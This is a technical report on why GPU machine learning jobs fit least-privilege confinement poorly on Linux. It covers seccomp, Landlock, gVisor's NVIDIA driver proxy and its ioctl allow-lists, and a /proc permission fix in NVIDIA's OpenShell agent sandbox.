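# Why machine learning workloads resist least-privilege confinement

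## Least privilege and the parts of a GPU job

In computer security, least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A program that resizes photographs needs to read some pictures and write others. It does not need to read saved passwords or change the operating system. Least privilege rules out both, so a fault in the program can damage some photographs but little else. Jobs that train or run machine learning models fit this rule badly. They do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them made by NVIDIA. On Linux, the usual operating system for these jobs, a program reaches a GPU through interfaces that the standard controls can allow or block only in large parts.

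### What the rule limits and what it leaves open

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gives the standard wording of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a faulty program does little harm if it has little access. They also wanted to make auditing easier, because if only a few programs hold a privilege, only a few need checking after someone misuses it.

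Least privilege was one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder offered because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Another, least common mechanism, applies directly to GPUs. Under this principle, designers should minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on, because each shared part is a possible path between users and all of them have to trust it. If a new function could go in either the supervisor (today's kernel, the core of the operating system) or a library that each user runs as their own code, it should go in the library. A GPU driver goes against this principle because a large part of it runs in the kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder considered such a violation a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design, not proof that the system was insecure.

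Two years earlier, Lampson (1973) had described a different problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives data to a service, which is a program that belongs to someone else. Even if the system blocks every unauthorized access, the service can still leak the data it was properly given. It can write the data to a file that the service's owner reads later, or encode a few bits in the bill. It can also vary its load on the machine so that another program running at the same time can read the message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, and the term is still used.

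Total isolation would stop a program from leaking its customer's data, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because a program that cannot call other programs cannot even call the supervisor to open a file. He instead required that anything a confined program calls also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it.

Least privilege limits what a program is granted, while Lampson's problem concerns what can leak through those grants. A training job with read access to one confidential dataset and write access to one output folder complies with least privilege, but it can still hide the dataset inside the model file it saves. A job with full administrator rights violates least privilege, yet it may leak nothing if the machine has no network and the operator wipes its disks afterwards. Engineers have since broadened "confinement"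 to mean limiting what a program can read, change or reach, whatever code it runs. This report uses the broader meaning from here on because it is the useful one for GPU jobs.

### The Linux controls

Linux applies several controls to a program as it starts, roughly in the order below. An action is allowed only if all of them permit it.

The Linux man page *capabilities(7)* says that traditional Unix systems divide processes into two kinds by user ID. Processes with user ID 0, the superuser or root, bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while all other processes are subject to the full set. Linux presents a device to programs as a file, such as /dev/nvidia0 for a GPU, with an owner and permissions like any other file, so an ordinary user with permission to open the GPU's device files can run GPU programs without being root.

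Capabilities divide root's power into units that can be granted separately, such as the power to change file ownership or to load code into the kernel. They are meant to support least privilege, so that an attacker who takes over a program with one capability gets less than root. But the units are uneven. CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone covers mounting filesystems, setting the machine's name, creating most kinds of namespace and performing administrative operations on many device drivers, among dozens of other things. According to the Linux man-pages, it can plausibly be called "the new root", and kernel developers should not make the problem worse. The coarseness is partly deliberate, since the same guidance is to attach a new feature to an existing capability where possible, to keep the list manageable. The design also has room for only 64 capabilities.

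According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. The eight types cover control groups (which account for and limit resources), communication between processes, the network, mounted filesystems, process IDs, clocks, user IDs and the machine's name. A container is a group of processes whose view is restricted in this way but which still run on the host's kernel. No namespace type covers devices in general. An operator can leave the GPU's device file out of a container, or forbid opening it with a separate control-group rule, but a container that can open the file reaches the host's own driver rather than a private copy.

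Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. Linux has about 400 of them and most programs use few, as Kerrisk (2023) notes in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*. Refusing unused calls is an easy way to shrink the attack surface, which is the code whose flaws a confined program could trigger. A filter can examine a call's number and its direct arguments. It cannot follow a pointer, an argument that gives only the address of the data, because another thread could change the data after the filter approved them and before the kernel used them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

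Landlock, the newest of these controls, lets a process restrict itself by listing the access it will still need. The kernel then limits the process and its future children to that list, and they cannot remove the restriction. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules for folders, for TCP and UDP network ports and, in the latest version, for capabilities and types of namespace. These last two address a weakness in user namespaces. Any user can create one and gain every capability inside it, which exposes kernel code that the program could not otherwise reach.

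These controls only partly restrict how a program uses the GPU. A program drives the GPU through ioctl, the system call that sends a device-specific command to a driver. Identity, namespaces and control groups determine whether the program can open the device file. Seccomp can check the command's number, but the command's content is usually in memory behind a pointer, which seccomp cannot follow. Landlock added a right for device ioctls in its fifth version (Linux 6.10, according to ManKier's *landlock* manual page), but that right covers every command the driver implements. It also applies only to device files that the process opens after restricting itself. Salaün calls the support "coarse-grained at the moment" and advises granting the right only on files that need it. This is worth doing for a GPU job because it closes off the machine's other devices, but it does not narrow the use of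 the GPU itself. Only the driver, which is the code one would like to protect, examines what the commands contain.

### What three kinds of boundary share with the host

Operators who do not want to rely on these controls alone put a larger boundary around the job. The three common kinds differ in how much of the host's own code the job can still reach.

A container shares the most with its host. Any system call that a filter doesn't block runs in the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose the host and every other container on it.

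A user-space kernel runs as a program between the container and the host kernel. The best-known is gVisor, a Google sandbox whose Sentry component answers the container's system calls itself. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, no call passes straight through to the host. The Sentry makes only a short, listed set of host calls of its own, and in the standard setup it may not open new files or create sockets. gVisor's developers also chose to implement only common, universal functions, and they list ioctls among the specialized interfaces they neither implement nor pass through.

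A GPU job cannot run under that last rule, so Google's engineers made an exception to it. gVisor's proposal, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), describes stand-in device files inside the sandbox that forward ioctls to the host's NVIDIA driver. It does not aim to isolate GPU jobs from one another any more than the driver and hardware already do. The proxy worked, and a gVisor walkthrough (2023) shows how to run the image generator Stable Diffusion on an NVIDIA T4 after switching on GPU support, which was off by default. According to the *GKE Sandbox* page for Google Cloud's hosted container service, the sandbox still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel but does not mitigate all flaws in the NVIDIA driver. Google also tells customers not to let sandboxed jobs take turns on one GPU. gVisor therefore still gives a GPU job a great deal of protection, though less than it would give a web server.

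A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, running on simulated hardware, but the host still supplies the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, and the code that imitates devices. gVisor's developers, who have a competing design, argue that this code can be more complex than a simple system call and that the supporting programs on the host often run without a sandbox. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle which design exposes less. For GPU work, where the driver runs matters more. With GPU passthrough, the host gives one virtual machine a whole physical GPU. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version in which the host's NVIDIA driver releases the card and the workload operates the hardware directly.

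| Boundary | What answers the job's system calls | Host software the job can still reach | Where the NVIDIA kernel driver runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The whole kernel, less what filters refuse | On the host |
| gVisor | The Sentry, in user space | A short list of calls, made by the Sentry | On the host, reached by forwarded ioctls |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The guest's kernel | The hypervisor and device emulation | In the guest |

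None of the three deals with leaks through the hardware, such as timing differences in a shared processor. gVisor, for example, leaves it to the host and the chip vendors to handle them.

### One matrix multiplication, from PyTorch to the GPU

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, a researcher multiplies two matrices with one short line of Python. Suppose this line is the first in the program to use the GPU, and both matrices start in main memory.

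PyTorch checks that the shapes and number formats match and arranges for the matrices to go to the GPU. It then calls cuBLAS, a linear algebra library in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general computation on its GPUs. cuBLAS picks a small GPU program, called a kernel, suited to matrices of that size. (This kind of kernel is unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) Everything so far happens in the user's own process, with the user's own rights, which is where Saltzer and Schroeder wanted shared functions to run.

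The CUDA driver library then opens device files and sends a series of ioctls from the job's process to the kernel driver, which runs inside the operating system's kernel and operates the GPU with full system privilege. These calls set up a workspace on the GPU, reserve memory there and create command queues. NVIDIA ships the kernel driver as five modules, of which nvidia is the core. A second, nvidia-uvm, shares memory between the processor and the GPU in CUDA programs, and the system generally loads it when a CUDA program starts, according to NVIDIA. The other three serve displays and direct transfers between the GPU and devices such as network cards.

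NVIDIA publishes the source of one version of these kernel modules and keeps a proprietary version for older cards. Cards from the Blackwell generation on work only with the open version. Outsiders can therefore read the kernel part of the driver, which helps them audit it. Publishing the source does not change which operations a job can request from the driver, and the user-space libraries are the same with either version.

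Below the driver is one more layer of software, the firmware on a small control processor called the GPU System Processor. NVIDIA's GPUs have contained this processor since the Turing generation, and NVIDIA's open modules depend on it. The kernel driver and the processor exchange messages through a command queue and a status queue. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes these queues for nouveau, the independent open-source driver for the same cards. The firmware runs on the card, where no Linux control applies to it.

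Finally, the GPU multiplies the matrices and leaves the result in its own memory. If the researcher's next line is another multiplication, it skips much of the path above. The queues now exist and the process can write to them directly, so the library usually starts further GPU programs without a system call. A system call filter can therefore check the setup of GPU work, but not most of the work itself.

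### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

The GPU fetches the matrices from main memory itself, using direct memory access (DMA). The processor could copy them piece by piece, but that would be slow and would keep it busy. Disks and network cards also use DMA.

Direct memory access (DMA) bypasses the processor's memory protection. In the simplest design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, hardware holds the lowest address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it, and checks every memory reference the processor makes against these two values. Only the supervisor may change them. Modern processors use tables of pages, which are small blocks of memory, instead of a single range, but they work on the same principle. A GPU's DMA reads and writes do not come from the processor, so the processor's hardware never checks them.

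Two other checks limit a GPU job's memory access instead. The GPU has its own page tables, which define the memory each job can reach. The kernel driver and firmware maintain these tables, and the job cannot write to them itself. The second check is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which sits between devices and main memory. The kernel sets which parts of memory a device may reach, and the IOMMU blocks access to the rest. If the IOMMU is switched off, only the GPU's page tables remain of these two checks.

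The IOMMU works well for limiting a device but poorly for limiting a job. It normally applies one set of permissions to a whole device, so it cannot distinguish between two jobs on the same GPU. It also permits access to any page the kernel has mapped for the device, including a page the driver mapped wrongly because of a flaw. It is effective when a single virtual machine owns the GPU, because the host can then restrict the GPU to that machine's memory even if the driver inside the virtual machine is hostile.

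### Why jobs end up with broad access

A job may have broader permissions than one would like for different reasons, and people who argue about GPU security often confuse these reasons.

Some of the access is technically necessary. A program that uses a GPU must have some way to send it commands and move data in and out. It needs this access whatever the settings or driver, though a different driver might allow narrower access.

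Some of the access a GPU job needs is undocumented, and engineers find it by trial. They deny an access, run the job, read the error and restore the access. The errors can be unhelpful. In one type of sandbox based on an unprivileged user namespace, CUDA fails to start with a generic operating-system error, even though the device files are visible and NVIDIA's monitoring tool runs normally. A list of permissions built this way is evidence only about the driver version and type of GPU tested, and the code that ran. It doesn't show whether GPU computing inherently requires the access or whether the need comes from how NVIDIA wrote the library.

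The rest of the access is granted for convenience. Somebody ran the container as root, or gave it all eight GPUs when it used one, because that worked the first time. Kernel developers have also granted broader privileges than a task needs. Until Linux 5.8, released in 2020, privileged performance monitoring required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which also allows mounting filesystems. Reading performance counters doesn't require that ability, and Linux 5.8 gave monitoring its own capability.

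People tend to choose convenience over least privilege because a missing permission is easier to notice than an extra one. Saltzer and Schroeder noted this difference when they argued for denying access by default. A missing permission stops the job and somebody complains within the hour, while an extra one goes unnoticed because the job still runs. A working GPU configuration is therefore weak evidence that the job needs every permission in it. Removing permissions until the job breaks gives better evidence of what it needs.

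### The argument in four steps

The case that GPU jobs resist least privilege, as something more than careless configuration, comes down to four claims:

1. GPU jobs need access that ordinary programs do not.
2. Existing controls cannot grant that access narrowly.
3. The excess carries real risk.
4. Outer boundaries do not remove the risk at acceptable cost.

All four have to hold. If the second fails, operators can write tighter rules. If the fourth fails, they can leave the job its broad access and run it inside a strong enough sandbox.

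The first claim requires showing that the GPU's interface differs in kind from those of other devices: that it is larger, specific to one vendor, and harder for outsiders to describe. The fact that a web server has no use for /dev/nvidia0 supports the claim but doesn't establish it, because every program reaches its disk and network through drivers too.

The "cannot" in the second claim may be too strong. Some of what looks impossible may only require work that nobody has done, or that would need NVIDIA's help. Seccomp can already distinguish ioctl numbers, and Salaün says that Landlock's ioctl support may become finer. A proxy like gVisor's could in principle inspect the memory behind the pointer, which a seccomp filter cannot do.

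The third claim requires actual flaws in code that a confined job can reach, and those flaws must have consequences outside the job. A large attack surface alone is not enough to support the claim.

The fourth depends on how many GPUs an organization has and how many people share them. A company that rents whole servers for a single training run loses little by running each server's share of the work in a virtual machine with its own GPUs. A university department with one GPU and ten students cannot give each student a separate GPU.

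## GPU device files and the commands behind them

An operator gives a container a GPU by adding a few device files to it. Access to a data file lets a program read or change the file's contents, but access to a GPU's device file lets it use the ioctl system call to send the kernel driver any command that the driver accepts from an ordinary user. NVIDIA's driver accepts hundreds of these commands. According to *TPU Support*, gVisor's guide to running Google's AI chips in its sandbox, ioctl causes many bugs in any kernel because its implementation is so complex.

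### What passes through the files

In 2023 gVisor's developers worked out which of the driver's files a CUDA program needs. They started from NVIDIA's code for preparing containers and found four kinds of file that give access to the kernel driver and that CUDA is known to require.

| File | Use | Kernel module behind it |
|---|---|---|
| /dev/nvidiactl | Commands to the driver as a whole | nvidia |
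| /dev/nvidia0, /dev/nvidia1 and so on | Commands to one GPU | nvidia |
| /dev/nvidia-uvm | Memory that the processor and GPU share | nvidia-uvm |
| /proc/driver/nvidia/params | Driver settings, read-only | nvidia |

An operator can use these files to control which GPUs a job can use. If a container has /dev/nvidia0 but not /dev/nvidia1, its job can open the first GPU but not the second. File permissions cannot allow some operations on that GPU and block others.

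Programs send most control commands to the GPU by calling ioctl on its device files. Data generally moves through memory that the driver maps into the program's address space, which the program reads and writes directly, without a system call. To map GPU memory, the program opens a device file again, uses an ioctl on a file it already has open to attach the details of the mapping to the newly opened file, and then asks Linux to map the new file. Because a CUDA program keeps opening device files as it maps memory, a common way to reduce a program's privileges, letting it open what it needs at startup and then forbidding it to open anything more, does not work well.

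The commands have layers. The driver tracks what a program is using, such as a block of GPU memory, as objects. Each object belongs to a class and has a number, called a handle, that the program uses to refer to it. To create an object, the program sends an allocation command that specifies the object's class. For many other operations, it sends a general control command containing a second command number, which gVisor's developers call "essentially another level of ioctls".

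In a recording made on one virtual machine, a minimal CUDA program sent 14 different ioctl commands to the core module. One of them was the general control command, through which programs issue further commands. By April 2026, gVisor recognized 183 of these further commands.

By default, the driver prevents a program that opens /dev/nvidiactl from using objects that belong to another program's open handle to the file. This protects one job's objects from another job, but it does not reduce the number of commands that either job can send.

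### What the standard controls can tell apart

A seccomp filter could allow the 14 commands and refuse all others, which is worth doing. But every control command reaches the filter under the same number, and the filter cannot read a command's parameters, so it cannot distinguish a request for the driver's build version from a request to operate on the GPU's hardware registers. Nor can it distinguish allocation requests by the class of object requested.

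Linux offers a partial way around this. A seccomp filter can pause a call and notify a supervising program, which reads the job's memory and decides what to do. The Linux kernel documentation advises the supervisor to copy all the parameters into its own memory before deciding, so that they cannot change during the check. But if the supervisor then lets the kernel carry out the call, the driver reads the original parameters from the job's memory, where another thread may have changed them. The supervisor can rely on its check only if it makes the call itself, using its own copy.

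Landlock's device right is even coarser than seccomp. Günther Noack, the Google engineer who developed the right, told Salaün and other kernel developers in April 2024 that it could not filter by device number or ioctl number. They had agreed to start with a simple version and add finer restrictions later, but as of October 2026, Salaün's documentation still listed none.

Noack's comparison with OpenBSD helps explain the delay. OpenBSD keeps several lists of permitted ioctls for different kinds of program, such as those that use audio or a terminal. Linux promises more backward compatibility than OpenBSD, so its developers would find it harder to correct such a list once programs depended on it. Noack also found that drivers handle ioctls in code scattered across the kernel, and that some drivers do work before checking whether they support a command, so even an unsupported command can run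 driver code. The few commands that Landlock always permits on device files are therefore ones that the kernel answers without calling the driver.

Finer rules are possible where someone maintains lists of allowed commands. Android uses SELinux, an access-control system whose rules the manufacturer sets for the whole phone. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes a template that each manufacturer fills in with the exact ioctl commands of its own GPU driver. According to the Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering*, apps can send the ordinary commands, but production phones block deprecated commands and those meant for driver development. Profiling commands work only from the developer shell or in apps that their developers have marked as debuggable.

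SELinux also runs on servers, but this template would achieve less with NVIDIA's driver. The template distinguishes commands by ioctl number, and most of NVIDIA's control commands share one number, so a filter has to read their parameters to tell them apart.

### How nvproxy checks a command

gVisor's driver proxy, nvproxy, reads the parameters and then makes the call from its own copy. Suppose that the CUDA library in a sandboxed job asks the driver to create an object.

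1. The library sends an ioctl on /dev/nvidiactl. Inside the sandbox this file is a stand-in, so the call goes to the Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, and not to the host.
2. The Sentry looks up the command in its lists for the exact version of the host's driver. In gVisor's code each version has four lists: commands for the main device files, commands for the shared-memory file, control commands and object classes. An allocation has to pass twice, once as a command and once for the class it contains. The Sentry refuses anything that is not on the lists.
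3. The Sentry copies the parameters into its own memory, together with any further data they point to. The job can no longer change what the driver will read.
4. The Sentry translates the copy. Addresses in the job's memory would be wrong for a call that the Sentry makes, so it replaces them with the addresses of its own copies. It also replaces the number of any stand-in file with the number of the real file behind it.
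5. The Sentry sends the ioctl to the host's driver.
6. The Sentry copies the results back into the job's memory, and the library carries on.

Each command and class has its own parameter format, so gVisor's developers have to add them one by one. They planned to find out which ones CUDA needs by running typical programs under a tracing tool on various GPUs, and to have the proxy log every command it did not recognize.

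For a simple command, the Sentry mostly checks the form of the parameters. It has a record of how large they should be and which of them are addresses, but it does not check whether the values make sense. The developers considered restricting values as well, which would shrink the attack surface further. They expected this to slow their work and noted that new restrictions are hard to add after launch because they can break programs people already run. They also could not estimate the benefit, because NVIDIA's regular notices of driver vulnerabilities contain too little detail to determine how many such a filter would stop.

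Copying does not work for CUDA's "managed" memory, which both the processor and the GPU can use and whose pages the driver moves between the two as needed. The Sentry cannot intercept the GPU's requests for these pages, so it has to map the real /dev/nvidia-uvm file into the job, as an ordinary container would. Mapped memory also delayed support for a gVisor operating mode that uses hardware virtualization. As nixprime explains in *Allow nvproxy to be enabled on platform/kvm*, that mode set the processor to cache all memory in the ordinary way, which is not generally correct for device memory.

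The proxy also loosens the restrictions on the Sentry. Normally the Sentry may not open files on the host, but nvproxy has to open the real device files. If an attacker took over the Sentry, the host's seccomp filter could still limit it to the permitted ioctl numbers but could not check the parameters, so the lists of control commands and classes would no longer protect the driver.

The 2023 design has two stated non-goals: graphics rendering and extra isolation between GPU jobs. Leaving out graphics improves security because the lists need only the commands that CUDA uses. The design also adds no protection against misdirected DMA. When a subscriber to the mailing list gVisor Users (2023) asked whether gVisor stops a job from issuing arbitrary DMA on a machine without an IOMMU, gVisor developer Jamie Liu replied that gVisor adds no hardware-level isolation beyond what NVIDIA's kernel driver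 configures.

### Commands that gVisor forwarded unchecked

Until at least April 2026, some control commands bypassed the checks that the Sentry applied to the 183 it recognized. *nvproxy*, a change that ibondarenko1 proposed to gVisor's code that month, identified two groups of these commands, an older set for the GPU's firmware and a family that NVIDIA has not documented. For both groups, the Sentry copied up to a megabyte of data from the job and passed it to the host's driver without examining it.

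ibondarenko1 proposed that the Sentry refuse both groups. Ordinary CUDA programs should not notice, in ibondarenko1's view, because these interfaces are deprecated or undocumented. If a program turned out to need one of the commands, gVisor could allow that command and check its parameters.

A gVisor maintainer, ayushr2, replied on 11 April, supporting the change in principle and agreeing that it would reduce how much of the driver a job can reach, but had doubts about both of ibondarenko1's assurances. Programs were still using the undocumented family with version 525 of the driver. Most users of Google's container service had since moved to version 580 or later, and NVIDIA might have updated its libraries by then, but ayushr2 had not tested this. gVisor also could not check the parameters of a command whose format nobody outside NVIDIA knows. ayushr2 asked a second maintainer's opinion.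 Google had not merged the change at that point.

Testing could settle the first doubt. If ordinary CUDA workloads run on every supported driver version while the Sentry refuses both groups, closing the gap would barely affect users. The second doubt is harder to resolve because, without a description of a command's parameters, gVisor can only refuse the command or forward whatever the job sends.

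ibondarenko1 also pointed out that gVisor's equivalent proxy for TPUs, Google's AI chips, checks every ioctl's parameters and rejects unknown commands. Google designs the TPU as well as the sandbox, so its engineers can find out what each command does. The comparison is not exact, because the two drivers have different interfaces. Still, it suggests that some of the trouble with NVIDIA's driver comes from missing documentation and not from anything an AI chip inherently needs.

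### A separate permission for profiling

Some commands are risky even when the Sentry can check their form. Profiling tools, for example, measure how a program uses the GPU so that its developer can make it faster. If two containers share a GPU, one could use the same measurements to learn what the other is doing, which is a side-channel attack.

For this reason, *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026) proposed to support Nsight, NVIDIA's profiling tools, only as an opt-in. gVisor groups the driver's functions into capabilities, and the operator chooses which ones a sandbox may have. Under the proposal, even an operator who allows "all" capabilities would have to name profiling separately. During the review, luiscape also dropped a device file from the change because Nsight did not strictly require it.

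It is sensible to separate the profiling commands from the rest of the interface. Developers profile a training program while tuning it, and they can do that on a GPU nobody else is using. The long run that follows doesn't need the profiler. The profiling commands are also among the more powerful ones. One of them carries the address of a list of operations on the GPU's registers, so the proposal includes a special handler that copies the list into the Sentry's memory before forwarding the command.

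ayushr2 approved most of the change in late April 2026. The attempt to submit it then failed, because the change referred to a parameter structure that does not exist in NVIDIA's driver. The maintainer thought that the command in question probably had no parameters at all. The change was still open at that stage. The mistake was a small one, and gVisor's checks caught it, but somebody has to get such details right for every command on the lists.

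### The cost of keeping the lists current

NVIDIA requires its libraries and kernel driver to have matching versions, and it does not guarantee a stable interface between them. A list of allowed commands that is correct for one version can therefore be wrong for the next. gVisor includes a command that prints the driver versions it supports. In 2023 its developers expected to extend support within months beyond the specific versions in their first walkthrough.

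GPU support in the gVisor sandbox has broadened, but it still depends on the driver version. As of October 2026, Google Cloud supported only the latest and default driver versions for each release of its container service. It did not support the older V100 and P100 cards, which use NVIDIA's proprietary driver. In 2023, gVisor's developers found that programs send control commands to this driver that do not appear in the published source code. Google Cloud also leaves out some GPU features, including RDMA, which lets machines read and write each other's memory over a network, and considers customers' requests for features case by case. An operator who wants an unsupported driver version, perhaps because it fixes a security flaw, may have to wait until the sandbox supports it.

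In a 2024 report on gVisor's *nvproxy*, engineers at Modal, a company that rents out GPUs, described a training program that got stuck when it used several GPUs, on both A100 and H100 cards. gVisor's log showed a control command that was not in its lists. The command exports a GPU object as a file, and a developer, ayushr2, added it. The program then got further but ran into more missing commands, including one that imports an object from a file. The engineers added those too, but their test program still did not work.

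gVisor may not have been the only cause. ayushr2 first ran the program without trouble on an A100 in Google's cloud, and later found that it got stuck even without gVisor. The commands really were missing from the list, but adding them did not cure the program. The case also shows that one program can send different commands on different machines. ayushr2 suspected the driver version or something about Oracle's cloud, where Modal was running it.

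The second failure is harder to recognize as a sandbox problem. As pawalt reported in *mlx_lm fails to import due to cudaMemAdvise invalid argument*, the language model library mlx-lm loads in an ordinary container but not under gVisor. pawalt traced this to a single CUDA call, which advises the driver that the program will mostly read a block of managed memory and rarely write to it. Allocating the memory works, but this call fails with the error "invalid argument", even though a different kind of advice about the same memory succeeds. A developer who saw the error without knowing about the sandbox would probably look for a mistake in the library. By November 2025 the report had no fix and no assignee.

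The library depended on managed memory, a feature that gVisor's developers had considered uncommon. When they designed the proxy, they checked two popular frameworks and found one use in PyTorch outside its tests and apparently none in TensorFlow. That was a reasonable basis for deciding what to build first, but they could not predict from it what a library would need two years later.

In both cases the sandbox failed safely, since the job stopped and the driver did not receive a command that gVisor couldn't handle. But the user's quickest fix is to run the job in an ordinary container, which removes the filter, so a list that is slightly too short can protect less than a longer one.

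### How far the interface can be narrowed

With gVisor, an operator can already limit a CUDA job to one GPU and a reviewed list of compute commands, and run it in a sandbox without profiling. This gives the job much narrower access than an open device file would. The claim that existing controls cannot grant the access narrowly is therefore too strong, at least for commands with a known format. It holds for seccomp and Landlock on their own. It also holds for the two groups of commands that gVisor forwarded unchecked, until somebody shows that CUDA can run without them or NVIDIA documents them.

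gVisor's lists cover what CUDA programs need in general, and any one job probably uses only part of that. An operator could shorten the lists further by recording the commands that a particular job sends and allowing only those. This would suit a service that runs the same model on the same type of GPU for months at a time. It would work poorly on a research cluster, where people change their code every day, and the training program from Modal shows that even a change of machine may be enough to break the list.

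A list of allowed commands has to include the ones that every GPU job needs to create objects, map memory and set up queues for its work. These commands run code in the kernel driver, and a job can still reach a flaw in that code however short the list is. The list also cannot cover the work that a job then sends through its queues without a system call. The driver, the firmware and the GPU itself have to provide the protection for that work.

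## Process files and system calls that CUDA needs at startup

Before a CUDA program gives the GPU any work, NVIDIA's library also creates threads, writes to files that describe running processes, and makes system calls unrelated to the GPU. If Linux refuses any of these operations, the program may not start. NVIDIA engineers ran into such a failure in spring 2026 in OpenShell, the company's open-source sandbox for AI agents. Their fix and the reasoning behind it are public.

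### OpenShell's rules for files and system calls

In an OpenShell policy file, the operator lists the paths that programs in the sandbox may only read and the paths they may also change. Programs can't access any other paths, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. OpenShell turns the two lists into Landlock rules before the agent starts. To change them, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one.

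In the March 2026 preview, NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* listed seven read-only paths. Most hold system software, settings and logs. One is /proc, a directory of virtual files that show running processes and the kernel, and partly control them.

OpenShell's rules for system calls are fixed. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, as of June 2026, lists 21 calls that the seccomp filter always blocks, including calls for mounting filesystems, debugging other processes and loading small programs into the kernel. The filter blocks four more when they are called with particular arguments, and it limits the kinds of network socket a program can create. It allows all other calls. Programs in the sandbox run as an ordinary user, and OpenShell rejects any policy that would run them as root.

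If the host's kernel lacks Landlock, OpenShell by default raises a high-severity alert but still starts the sandbox, without the file restrictions. Operators who don't want the sandbox to start in that case have to choose the stricter setting.

### How a thread's name stopped CUDA

Every running process has a directory under /proc, named after its process number. That directory contains a subdirectory for each thread, where a file called comm holds the thread's name. The name can be at most 15 characters long and helps people recognize the thread in monitoring tools. A program can change the name by writing to the file.

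CUDA writes thread names under /proc while it initializes. With /proc read-only, Landlock blocked the write and initialization failed with error 304, which means only that an operating-system call failed or the system does not support the operation. The error message contains no reference to /proc or thread names.

The GPU does not need named threads, and a thread can name itself through a system call without touching /proc. The standard C library writes to the comm file only when one thread names another, so NVIDIA's library probably names its helper threads from the thread that creates them. If so, the file must be writable because of that small programming choice and a decision to treat a failed write as fatal.

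The thread-name files would have been easy to miss because they belong to Linux, not the driver, and so do not appear in gVisor's list of the driver files that CUDA requires.

OpenShell's developers knew that CUDA needs to write to /proc. When an operator requests a GPU, OpenShell adds the paths that GPU programs need to the policy, and it was already supposed to make /proc writable. A later change explicitly wrote the default read-only paths, including /proc, into the policy. OpenShell then skipped adding /proc as writable because it was already listed. CUDA stopped working, although neither piece of code was unreasonable on its own.

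OpenShell's tests did not catch this because they relied on nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool. The tool can list the GPUs without starting CUDA, so it works even in a sandbox where no CUDA program can run. The project's GPU roadmap describes these tests and lists a basic CUDA program as the next step.

### Three attempts to reopen /proc

The repair was OpenShell's change 1522, opened on 22 May 2026. *fix(sandbox): restore GPU filesystem baseline* (elezar, 2026) describes a prototype that allowed writes only under /proc/self/task. /proc/self links each process to its own directory, so this appears to let every program name its own threads.

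The test failed with error 304. It ran a shell script, which started a CUDA program as a new process with its own number and its own directory under /proc. A Landlock rule applies to the directory that the shortcut leads to when OpenShell creates the rule, so it did not cover the new process's directory. OpenShell could not have listed that directory in advance because it did not exist yet, and a process cannot widen its Landlock rules later. Most training jobs would fail the same way, since a script or launcher usually starts the program that uses the GPU.

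By 28 May elezar, an NVIDIA engineer, had a working version. Landlock divides file access into separate rights, and this version granted only the right to write to existing files. The right applied to all of /proc, but only in sandboxes with a GPU. The basic CUDA test passed in both OpenShell and a plain Docker container used as a control. The policy still listed /proc as read-only because OpenShell applied the exception separately as the sandbox started.

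NVIDIA did not keep that version. The final one, *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026), merged on 3 June, makes OpenShell move /proc from the read-only list to the read-write list and write a message to the log whenever the operator requests a GPU. During the review, elezar explained that the earlier versions had missed several edge cases because they were "trying to detect user intent with insufficient signal". When a policy lists /proc as read-only, OpenShell cannot tell whether the operator chose that setting or kept the default.

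elezar left that question to a follow-up, change 1629, which was to let operators state what should happen when their policy conflicts with what a GPU needs. The reviewer, pimlock, had taken a first look at it by 2 June. pimlock liked that the policy would then give the full picture of what a sandbox allows. Change 1629 was still a proposal when elezar merged 1522, so the merged code did not yet give operators that choice.

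The merged version grants only slightly more access than the write-only exception did. On an ordinary disk, read-write access also lets a program create, rename and delete files, but programs cannot do those things in /proc, where the kernel supplies all the files. The merged version also puts the write permission where an auditor will look, whereas an auditor reading the write-only version would have seen /proc described as read-only when programs could write to it.

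This mainly hurts operators who listed /proc as read-only on purpose, because OpenShell overrides their setting and the only notice they get is a log message. Some of them may not need CUDA, for instance if they want the GPU only for monitoring or graphics.

### What a writable /proc adds

CUDA needs to write to one small file for each thread it names, but the Landlock grant covers writes to all of /proc. Some files there change how the kernel treats a single process, such as how readily it kills that process when memory runs out. Others change settings for the whole machine. Landlock no longer stops a program in a GPU sandbox from writing to any of these files.

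Linux's older checks still apply, since Landlock only adds restrictions to them:

- The kernel accepts a new thread name only from a thread in the same process, so a program cannot rename the threads of another program.
- The machine-wide settings belong to root, and OpenShell runs its programs as an ordinary user.
- For the more sensitive files of another process, the kernel applies the same check that it applies to a debugger. Landlock also stops a confined program from debugging processes outside its own restrictions, whatever the file rules are.
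- A Docker container normally has its own process numbers, so its /proc shows only its own processes. By default Docker also makes the machine-wide settings in /proc read-only.

The change therefore removes one of several layers of protection but does not give the sandbox control of the machine. That layer would have mattered if another had failed, for example through a flaw in the kernel code that handles a writable file. It also mattered inside the sandbox, where the agent and the programs it starts all run as the same user, so ordinary file ownership does little to separate them.

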